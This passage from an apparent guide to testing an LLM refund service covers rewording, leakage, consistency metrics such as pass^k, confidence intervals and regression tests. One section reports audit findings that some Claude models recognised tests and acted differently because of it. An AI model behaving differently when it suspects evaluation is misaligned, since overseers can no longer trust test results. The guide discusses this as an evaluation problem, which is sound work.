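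The original wording of a question can also mislead. Again for the median model, the original wording gave the opposite result to most of the equivalent wordings on 15.3% of TruthfulQA questions and 11.3% of MMLU questions. A developer who studied a failure on one of these questions in detail might end up explaining a problem specific to that wording.

Repeating a single message overstates reliability. In a controlled comparison, the chance that five attempts all succeeded was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. Average accuracy also hides failures that depend on wording. Four models scored within 2.8 points of one another on school maths problems, but the share of problems they solved in every wording differed by up to 11.1 points.

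Faghih and colleagues made their rewordings in three steps, which a developer could copy:

1. A model rewrites the question, following an instruction to change its structure (for example, by reordering clauses) or its tone (formal, casual, polite).
2. Code discards any version that shares more than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
3. Two other models check that the meaning is unchanged.

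Human annotators agreed with the checks on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs. Refund messages need a further check against the policy, because a model may treat "arrived broken" and "has stopped working" as equivalent even if the policy covers only damage in transit.

Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that these rewordings approximate how people write but are not a sample of what people write. Zhao makes the same point about an earlier experiment by Sclar and colleagues, in which changing the prompt format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. The experiment shows that format can affect accuracy, but the effect in use depends on which formats people choose. Messages drawn at random from the log already contain the wordings people use, in the proportions they use them, so adding ten rewordings of each complaint would count that variation twice. The developer can report the reworded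 cases separately, or divide each case's weight among its versions.

Testing two wordings of half the questions takes as many runs as testing one wording of all of them. On every benchmark except the smallest, the two-wording test estimated the average success rate across wordings about as precisely as the conventional test estimated accuracy.

### Near-duplicates

A log contains many near-copies. An impatient customer sends the same complaint three times, and a delayed lorry produces 200 messages about one event. The 80% rule above finds many of them. "My lamp arrived broken" and "Hello, my lamp arrived broken today" share four words, which is all of the shorter message, so they count as duplicates. The rule would miss "The light turned up in bits", which makes the same complaint but shares no words with either message.

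Near-duplicates make a test look more informative than it is. If 400 cases are really 100 messages in four versions each, the results may carry little more information than 100 cases would, and the standard error formulas above will understate the uncertainty. But deleting the copies would underrepresent those 200 angry customers, who were part of the real traffic. The developer can instead keep a few messages from each cluster and weight them to represent the whole cluster.

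### Held-out cases and leakage

Developers improve a prompt by running it on test cases, reading the failures and editing the prompt. As they repeat this, the score on those cases gradually rises above the prompt's true pass rate. If ten versions of a prompt all have a true pass rate of 95%, and their scores on 100 cases vary independently, the best of the ten will score about 98% on average. A developer who picks that version and reports its score as an improvement is mistaken, because the extra three points are due to chance.

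The remedy is to divide the cases into a development set, which the team uses freely, and a held-out set, which it runs only to judge a finished version. The split should keep all messages about the same order together. Otherwise, a customer's first complaint might be in the development set and her reminder in the held-out set. The held-out set also becomes less useful each time the team looks at the results, and if the team checks them often, it soon becomes a second development set.

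Leakage occurs when a case, or its answer, reaches the system under test other than through the test itself. A developer may paste a failed case into the prompt as an example, so the model only has to copy the answer. If the service searches old customer tickets, it may retrieve the one from which the developer built the case. A model fine-tuned on last year's correspondence may have learned from the messages used as cases. The College of Policing therefore requires a test on data that the tool hasn't been trained on. Code can search the prompt, the ticket index and the training files for each held-out message, using the same overlap rule as for near-duplicates. The shop can't search a provider's training data, which is a good reason not to publish its cases.

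### Privacy

Customers' messages contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, which more people can read once the messages are copied into a case set. The developer should replace personal details before anyone adds a message to the set. Realistic substitutes work better than placeholders, because a message signed "[NAME]" no longer resembles real traffic. The same invented name has to appear in the order record, or the service may refuse the refund because the names don't match. Amounts, dates and spelling mistakes should stay, because they affect the result.

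The shop should keep a private link from each case to its source so that it can delete the case if the customer asks for their data to be erased. The College of Policing also tells police forces to complete a data protection impact assessment. Privacy rules may exclude some messages. If these are mostly complaints about medical products, for example, the set will underrepresent such complaints, but experts can write cases to fill the gap.

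### Refreshing the set

The overall pass rate can change because the mix of requests changes, even if the service handles each kind of request as well as before. If disputes rise from 9% to 27% of traffic after Christmas, at the expense of routine requests, the overall pass rate falls from 97.0% to 95.6%. The developer can calculate this from the existing group results without any new runs. Small changes in a group's share are usually due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 requests, a 9% share has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

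Other changes require new cases or corrected answers. A new product line brings new kinds of complaints, and a new refund policy makes some stored answers wrong. Zhao recommends a dated profile that records its gaps and the changes that should trigger an update, with light monitoring between larger test campaigns. A shop might check the traffic shares every month, add a fresh random sample every quarter, and review every expected answer when the policy changes.

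If a team replaces the test cases and the prompt in the same week, it can't tell why the score changed. A fall from 97% to 94% could mean that the new prompt is worse or that the new cases are harder. The team can find out by running the old prompt on the new cases. It should also keep past failures in the development set after a refresh, since a fault that has disappeared from recent traffic can still return.

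### Models that suspect a test

A representative message can still get an unrepresentative reply if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 had taken a situation for a test and that this had influenced what it did. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

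As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether the model's awareness of being tested makes its behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic described the effects on the behaviour of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, as modest. Those assessments concern alignment, and a routine refund request gives a model less reason to suspect a test than a scenario that tempts it to misbehave. Still, a developer can easily remove obvious clues, such as order number 12345, a customer called Test User, or a system prompt that mentions an evaluation.

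The developer should then compare the harness with live results. The College of Policing advises a trial with a limited number of users after laboratory tests. A shop could have people label a random sample of 400 live replies. If 94% are acceptable, against 97% in the harness, the gap is about twice its standard error and probably isn't due to chance. The model's suspicion that it is being tested is only one possible cause of such a gap. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) found that a large industrial system's reliability in a beta test differed from its expected reliability, and attributed this to a difference in operational profile.

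To help distinguish these explanations, the developer can replay the 400 live requests in the harness, using the data as it stood at the time. If about 94% pass again, the original cases were probably too easy. If 97% pass, the test conditions may be changing the replies, and the developer should compare the prompts, tools and settings before concluding that the model has recognised the test.

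## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

A representative set of cases shows how often the refund service succeeds across all its traffic. To find out whether the service handles the same request the same way every time, the developer must run each case repeatedly and compare the results. Consistency is how much those results agree, whether or not they are correct.

### What should stay the same

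The developer first has to choose what to compare:

| Runs agree if they have the same | How to compare them | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Match the strings | Another program reads the raw text, or an engineer needs an exact replay |
| Parsed answer | Match the decision and the amount | Customers with the same complaint should get the same refund |
| Meaning | Group the replies by what they assert | Explanations and summaries |
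| Success | Match the verdicts of the checks | Several different answers are acceptable |
| Sequence of actions | Match the logs of tool calls | Audits, debugging and cost control |

Runs can agree on one measure and differ on another. If one run refunds £80 for the lamp and another passes the customer to a person, both fail, so they have the same pass/fail result but give different answers.

For the refund service, the decision and the amount matter most. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025) says that in many countries, giving different answers to customers with identical questions counts as deception or discrimination and may entitle them to compensation.

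### Agreement rates

The total agreement rate is the share of cases in which all N runs match. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues calculated it separately for the raw text and the answer parsed from it. They ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero. In one set, which asked for the funniest edit of a film or band name, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95.2% of questions, but its ten texts were not all identical for any question. On college maths, it chose the same option every time on only half of the questions. Newer models may agree more often, but when they explain their choices, their texts will probably still match less often than their answers.

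The total agreement rate falls as the number of runs rises. If a case gives its usual answer 95% of the time, the probability that all runs match is 60% for 10 runs and 8% for 50. Two rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of runs.

Pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of runs that match, doesn't have this problem. In the earlier 20 runs of the lamp case, 17 refunded £30, two refunded £80 and one passed the customer to a person. These runs form 190 pairs, of which 137 match (136 pairs of £30 refunds and one pair of £80 refunds), so pairwise agreement is 137/190, or 72%. Total agreement for this case is zero, as it would be if all 20 answers were different.

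### Entropy and semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If answer i occurs in a share pᵢ of the runs, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when every run gives the same answer and one bit when the runs split evenly between two answers. The 20 lamp runs have an entropy of 0.75 bits. If all three unusual runs had refunded £80, the entropy would be 0.61 bits, because the failures would all be the same mistake.

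This formula would treat every rewording as a new answer if it were applied directly to the reasons. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the texts by meaning. Two texts belong to the same group if each implies the other, and pᵢ is then the share of texts in group i. Suppose ten runs produce ten different sentences, of which eight cite the damage to the lamp, one cites a late delivery and one calls the refund a goodwill gesture. The entropy of the raw texts is 3.3 bits, the highest value possible with ten runs. The semantic entropy is 0.9 bits, and it would be zero without the last two reasons, which an engineer should read.

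A model usually does the grouping, so a developer should check a sample of its groups against human judgements, as with a model grader.

### pass@k and pass^k

Agreement and entropy ignore whether the answers are right. Two other measures count successes. For one case, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If the case has a true pass rate of p, and the runs are independent,

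pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ.

The harness doesn't know p, so it estimates both from n runs with c successes:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. The harness then averages the estimates over all cases.

Code generation researchers popularised pass@k in 2021. It suits tasks where something can pick out a successful attempt. For example, a programmer can generate ten versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes. The refund service can't pick the best of ten decisions, because it sends the money after the first. In 2024, τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates airline customer service, introduced pass^k for services like this.

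Both formulas need separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows what happens when a harness counts unit tests as runs. Two agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests, four of ten for the first agent and two of five for the second. The misused formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6% for the first agent and 100% for the second, although a single program gives no information about what five attempts would achieve. Similarly, a refund reply that meets three of its four checks is still one run.

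### Two services with the same pass rate

Suppose two versions of the refund service both pass 90% of runs. With version A, 80% of cases always pass and the other 20% pass half the time. With version B, every case passes 90% of the time.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.4% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 81% | 59% |
| pass^20 | 80% | 12% |

Pass^5 is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or 81%, for version A and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for version B. Running each case only once would give a pass rate of about 90% for both versions and would not show this difference.

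Version A is much easier to fix. Its failures all come from one fifth of the cases. If these are late deliveries, for example, the shop can send late deliveries to a person and safely automate the rest. Version B has no such group to set aside, but pass@5 ranks it higher because each of its cases almost certainly succeeds at least once in five runs.

If the overall pass rate is 90%, pass^5 (the average probability that a case passes all five runs) can be anywhere from 59% to 90%. It is 59% if every case passes 90% of the time, and 90% if 90% of cases always pass and the rest always fail. Raising the overall pass rate to the fifth power gives only the lower limit, so the harness has to calculate pass^5 for each case before averaging.

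pass^5 describes five runs of the same case. For five different customers drawn at random, the chance that all five get a correct decision is 59% with either version.

### The outcome-consistency score

Outcome consistency measures how far the runs of a case agree on success, whether they pass or fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define it as the average over cases of

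(2p − 1)².

A case scores 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Version A scores 0.80 and version B scores 0.64.

A service that refused every refund would score 1 as well, so the score means little without the pass rate beside it.

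### Estimates from few runs

Suppose a case passes eight times in ten runs, and the developer wants to estimate pass^8. There are 45 ways to choose eight runs out of ten, and only one of them contains all eight successes, so the formula above gives 1/45, or 2.2%. The plug-in estimate, which raises the observed pass rate to the eighth power, gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

The first estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. If the true pass rate is 80%, the true pass^8 is 16.8%. A ten-run test then gives an estimate of 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these estimates average 16.8%, but only the 20% is close to that value. The plug-in estimate varies less but averages 28.7%, which is far too high.

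The unbiased estimate therefore works well for an average over hundreds of cases but badly for a single case. On difficult tasks, it also returns zero too often to distinguish weak models from one another. For that reason, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, reports the plug-in estimate and states that it is biased. A developer who uses the plug-in estimate should also state this, since figures from the two methods aren't comparable. Keeping k well below n avoids most of these problems. For pass^2, the same eight successes in ten runs give 62% with the unbiased estimate and 64% with the plug-in estimate.

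Outcome consistency is also too high when there are few runs. A case that passes by coin flip has a true score of 0, but five runs can't split evenly. They score 0.04 if they split three to two, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 1 if they all agree by chance. The average is 0.2. With K runs, the bias is

4p(1 − p) / K,

so 20 runs would reduce it to 0.05 for the coin-flip case. A developer can also remove it by multiplying the score by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. The result is twice the pairwise agreement on success, minus 1. It can be negative for a single case, which is harmless in an average.

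### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented the largest comparison of this kind at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, setting the temperature to zero where the model allowed it and leaving reasoning models at their default settings.

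The team wanted to know whether more accurate agents had also become more reliable. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency for the 15 agents ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. (The team's earlier announcement, *New Paper*, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The formula they used at the time mistakenly scored every task as zero unless all its runs agreed.)

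Three of the tracker's pages, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*, give these results for τ-bench:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 |

GPT-5.5 is 19 points more accurate than GPT-5.2 but hardly more consistent, though 26 tasks are too few to say much about the difference in consistency. The three accuracies match 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, and no number of successes in 130 runs would produce them, so the figures probably come from three runs per task, although the paper describes five. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if all the runs agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's score would then mean that its runs agreed on 21 tasks, one more than GPT-5.2's.

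The kind of task makes a larger difference. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The score also covers the agent's actions and use of resources. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent browsing the web can go wrong in more ways. This is encouraging for the refund service, which is more like τ-bench than GAIA, but wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation on τ-bench.

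The team used two measures to compare actions. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other divides the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose one run of a larger refund service reads the order, searches the policy, checks the courier and pays, and a second run searches the policy before reading the order. Both runs use each type of action equally often, but turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of four steps, so the sequence score is only 0.5. The agents in the study also chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.

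Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task and so varying more between runs. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy did.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used one agent program for each, so another program might give different results. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. They also warn that testing at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

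Consistency is still worth measuring separately from accuracy, because no current model is close to always being right on realistic tasks. The team concedes that a model that is always right is also always consistent. Below perfect accuracy, though, two models can fail equally often and still differ in consistency as much as versions A and B.

### Causes of inconsistency in computer-use agents

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One strong agent, Agent S3 running GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of tasks, so the result of a single run on those tasks depended on luck.

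The researchers then tried to remove possible causes of variation one at a time. They first made decoding deterministic in three smaller open models, using a temperature of zero and batch-invariant software. With these settings, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen-3VL-8B. If the runs had become fully repeatable, pass^3 would have equalled the pass rate. Qwen's pass rate was 29.3%, so something other than token sampling still varied.

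Clearer instructions helped more reliably. The researchers rewrote each task to state what counted as success, and pass^3 rose for all three of the larger models they tried:

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Feedback and retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 63% |

In the last column, a simulated user told the agent what it got wrong and let it try again up to five times. Both methods used the benchmark's own scoring rules, which real users can't supply, so the gains in practice may be smaller.

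The result still matters for the refund service. If some runs return £30.00 and others return £34.99, the policy may simply lack a rule on postage, which a developer could add in one sentence. When runs disagree, a developer should therefore read the answers and check whether the instructions allow both.

### Consistent and wrong

As with a frozen output, agreement between repeated runs doesn't show that the answer is right. Something false the model learned in training, a misleading sentence in the prompt or a wrong figure in the order record can cause the same error in every run.

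Pinhanez and colleagues measured how common such errors are on MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions. They asked each question ten times and called the model consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 99% of questions, and 29% of all its answers were both consistent and wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 98% and 18%. Testing only for agreement would have missed these errors in both models.

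Agreement between runs is better evidence of correctness when the temperature is high enough for them to disagree. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, 81% of the answers its runs agreed on were right at a temperature of 0.3, and 94% were right at 1.0. But the runs agreed on only 11% of questions at 1.0, down from 53% at 0.3. A shop that sent refunds to a person whenever the runs conflicted would face the same trade-off, and it would pay for several runs per customer.

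In the Princeton study, Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency on τ-bench was fairly high mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. If the figures come from three runs, all the runs agreed on 19 of the 26 tasks. The other seven tasks each had at least one of its 16 successes, leaving at most nine, enough for three tasks to succeed in every run. It therefore failed at least 16 tasks every time.

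Newer models also often fail the same task on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial quality-control tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent had to analyse factory data and decide from the results whether to continue, change course or stop. The models completed 23% to 37% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 10% to 29% all three times (pass^3). The two measures rank the models differently. GLM-5.3-Flash tied for the highest pass@3, at 37%, but its pass^3 was 20%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^3, at 29%, with a pass@3 of 33%.

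In 18 of the tasks, a chart shows that the manufacturing process is unstable. The capability index measures how well a process stays within its limits and is valid only for a stable process, so the correct response is to leave it out and investigate the cause of the instability. In 216 of the 234 first attempts across all the models, the agent calculated the index anyway. Eight of the 13 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, failed all 18 tasks on all three attempts, so their outcome consistency on these tasks is 1, the maximum.

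Part of this result reflects strict scoring. The benchmark counts the forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report warns against relying on it. Human experts examined 32 failures in which an agent should have stopped or changed course, and found that 17 reports drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended a disqualified action. The other 15 withheld the invalid figure or used an acceptable alternative. The instructions mattered too. When Peng and colleagues told the agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy on decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on decisions to stop or change course stayed at 23%.

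A harness can keep these failures visible by sorting cases into always solved, sometimes solved and never solved, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do. The never-solved cases usually need a change to the prompt, the data or the model, or a correction to the test itself. A majority vote over several runs won't help them because, as with model graders, it only reinforces the more common answer.

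### When variation is harmless or useful

Variation in the refund reason is harmless if every version is true and polite. Lowering the temperature or using fixed wording to raise the text agreement rate doesn't help the customer, unless another program has to read the sentence.

For some tasks, consistency would be a fault. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. The shop also needs variety when it asks a model to write test messages from imaginary customers. Fifty versions of "my lamp arrived broken" would add little to the case set, so here the developer should require a minimum semantic entropy and check separately that each message is realistic.

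Varied actions can also be useful. An agent that knows several ways to find a delivery date can still answer when the courier's website is down. So Rabanser and colleagues advise leaving the action scores out of the total when flexibility matters more than a predictable procedure. If one step must come before another, such as checking the customer's identity before making a payment, the developer should write a test for that rule. A sequence score can't replace this test, because an agent that always pays before checking identity would still score 1.

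## Deciding how many runs are needed and when a test passes

In 20 runs of the damaged lamp case, the refund service gave 17 acceptable replies, or 85%, and the shop requires 95%. The service may still be good enough, because a service with a true pass rate of 95% would get 17 or fewer out of 20 in about one of every 13 such tests. The rule for passing a test therefore has to allow for the difference between the observed and true pass rates, and the likely size of that difference depends on the number of runs.

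### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. The textbook interval for a pass rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable near 100%. After 20 passes in 20 runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even though the service could still fail.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this fault. It contains every candidate for the true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate instead of the observed one. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the two limits are

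[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For 45 passes in 50 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the true pass rate is 78.6% to 95.7%. The interval extends further below the observed 90% than above it because the true rate can't exceed 100%.

### Three possible verdicts

Bhardwaj compares the interval with the threshold. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the verdict is "inconclusive", meaning that there is not enough evidence. With a threshold of 85% and an observed rate of 90%, the verdict depends on the number of runs:

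| Runs | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6–95.7% | Not enough evidence |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6–94.5% | Not enough evidence |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1–93.4% | Pass |

Four times as many runs make the interval about half as wide.

Two hundred runs are not always enough for a service with a true pass rate of 90%, because such a service reaches 180 passes only slightly more than half the time. The developer needs about 470 runs for a 90% chance of a pass verdict, or about 13,100 if the true rate is 86%. Because a threshold just below the service's real performance requires so many runs, the shop should set the threshold at the lowest rate it can tolerate.

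### Approximate and exact intervals

The Wilson interval's 95% coverage is approximate, and for some combinations of true rate and sample size, the interval contains the true value less often. In the lamp case, for example, 17 passes in 20 runs give an interval of 64.0% to 94.8%, which lies just below the 95% requirement, so the verdict is "fail". But a service that exactly meets the requirement would get this verdict 7.5% of the time, although a 95% interval should miss on each side only about 2.5% of the time.

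The Clopper–Pearson interval is exact in the sense that it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate and number of runs. The Wilson interval doesn't have this guarantee. Bhardwaj says it does in the outline of his proof, but his full proof uses the exact interval. The exact interval for the lamp case is 62.1% to 96.8%, so the verdict changes to "not enough evidence".

The guarantee makes the exact interval wider. For 180 passes in 200 runs, its lower limit is 84.98%, so the test in the last row of the table would narrowly miss passing. With one more success, it would pass. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a few hundred runs, and the exact interval is safer when runs are few or a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

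### The dispute over small samples

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook interval for language model tests. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many specialised test sets are too small for the interval to be reliable. In its simulations with 100 cases, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results at random to see how much the average varies, also did poorly on small samples.

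They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible pass rates, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, S passes and F failures produce a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the credible interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. Many people mistakenly interpret a confidence interval this way.

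| Method | 17 of 20 pass | 20 of 20 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69.4–100.6% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 64.0–94.8% | 83.9–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 63.7–94.6% | 83.9–99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 62.1–96.8% | 83.2–100% |

The prior can affect the answer, which is the usual objection to Bayesian methods. A uniform prior has little influence, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proves that using one ranks models in the same order as their plain averages. A prior based on past performance is riskier in a regression test because it assumes that the new version resembles the old one, which is what the test should check. Suppose the old version passed 190 of 200 runs and the new version passes 15 of 20. With the old results as the prior, the estimated pass rate for the new version is 205/220, or 93%, although it failed a quarter of its runs.

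Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's method assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for test sets with thousands. For 180 passes in 200 runs, the textbook interval is 85.8% to 94.2%, with each limit less than a percentage point from Wilson's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against the bootstrap for small samples, but found that a Bayesian method for paired pass-or-fail results gets worse beyond about 125 cases. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

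### Dividing runs between inputs and repeats

Suppose the shop can afford 200 calls to the model. It could test 200 inputs once each or 40 inputs five times each. The better choice depends on two kinds of variance. The variance between inputs measures how much the true pass rate differs from one input to another. The variance within inputs measures how much repeated runs of the same input differ. With n inputs and K runs of each,

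SE = √( between / n + within / (nK) ).

For example, version A of the refund service always passes on 80% of inputs and passes half the time on each of the other 20%, so its average pass rate is 90%. The variance between inputs is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, and the average variance between runs of the same input is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

| Inputs | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.1 points |
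| 100 | 2 | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 20 | 6.5 points |

Every row uses 200 calls, so the within-input part of the error is the same in each. Using those calls on new inputs rather than repeat runs reduces the between-input part, so new inputs are the better way to estimate the overall pass rate when the shop has plenty of logged messages.

A developer who treats 40 inputs run five times as 200 independent results will calculate a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 3.5. The harness should average the runs of each input and then calculate the standard error from the 40 averages. Related inputs can also make the standard error too small. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary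 one.

The shop still needs repeats to measure consistency, so it could run most inputs once and a random subset of 40 five times.

Repeats also help when inputs are scarce. In Miller's hypothetical comparison of two models on 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision. In a true-or-false test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, greedy decoding removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them. One run per question is then no more precise than before, and additional runs don't help.

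The formula also assumes that the inputs are a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. If the shop cares only about 40 particular boundary cases, the variance between them adds no uncertainty, and five runs of each give a standard error of 1.6 points. But rerunning a fixed set can't show how much the result would change with different customers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that always repeat their answers and get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

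### Detecting a regression

A developer who changes the prompt wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a fall in performance at least as large as the observed one if the two versions are equally good. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, often 5%, the fall counts as a regression. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real fall of a given size.

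If the old and new pass rates are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. For a one-sided error rate of 5% and a power of 90%, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 215 runs per version. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 746, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

Bhardwaj also requires the observed fall to reach a minimum size, so that the harness doesn't block a release over a trivial change. This is sensible, but it weakens the test if the minimum equals the fall the shop wants to detect. If the minimum and the true fall are both ten points, the observed fall is below the minimum about half the time, so the test catches only about half of such regressions instead of the 90% stated in Bhardwaj's theorem. A minimum of five points avoids this problem.

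Comparing two confidence intervals by eye is less reliable than running a significance test. Suppose the old version passes 270 of 300 runs and the new one passes 252 of 300. Their intervals, 86.1–92.9% and 79.4–87.7%, overlap, but a one-sided test for a drop in the pass rate gives a p-value of about 1.4%, which is good evidence of a regression.

### Comparing versions on the same cases

Running both versions on the same cases usually gives a more sensitive test, because the difficulty of each case affects both results. Suppose the shop runs each version once on 400 messages:

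| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 352 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 20 |

The pass rate has fallen from 93% to 90%. The two versions disagree on 28 cases, and the new version is worse in 20 of them. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 20 or more heads in 28 tosses is 1.8%. If the developer ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate samples, the p-value would be about 6%, which is weaker evidence that the new version is worse.

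This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking whether a faster or compressed model has lost accuracy. The number of cases needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. At the 7% disagreement rate in the table, detecting a three-point fall with the same error rate and power as before takes about 670 cases. If each version were run on a separate sample, each sample would need about 1,480 cases.

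The number of results that change between two versions of a model is a poor measure of how much accuracy has been lost. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning a model, or changing its hardware or serving software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of its results with no significant loss of accuracy. They also compared two compressed variants of Llama 3.1 8B with the original. The variant that differed on 8.7% of questions was as accurate as the original, but the one that differed on 9.0% had lost 0.8 points of accuracy.

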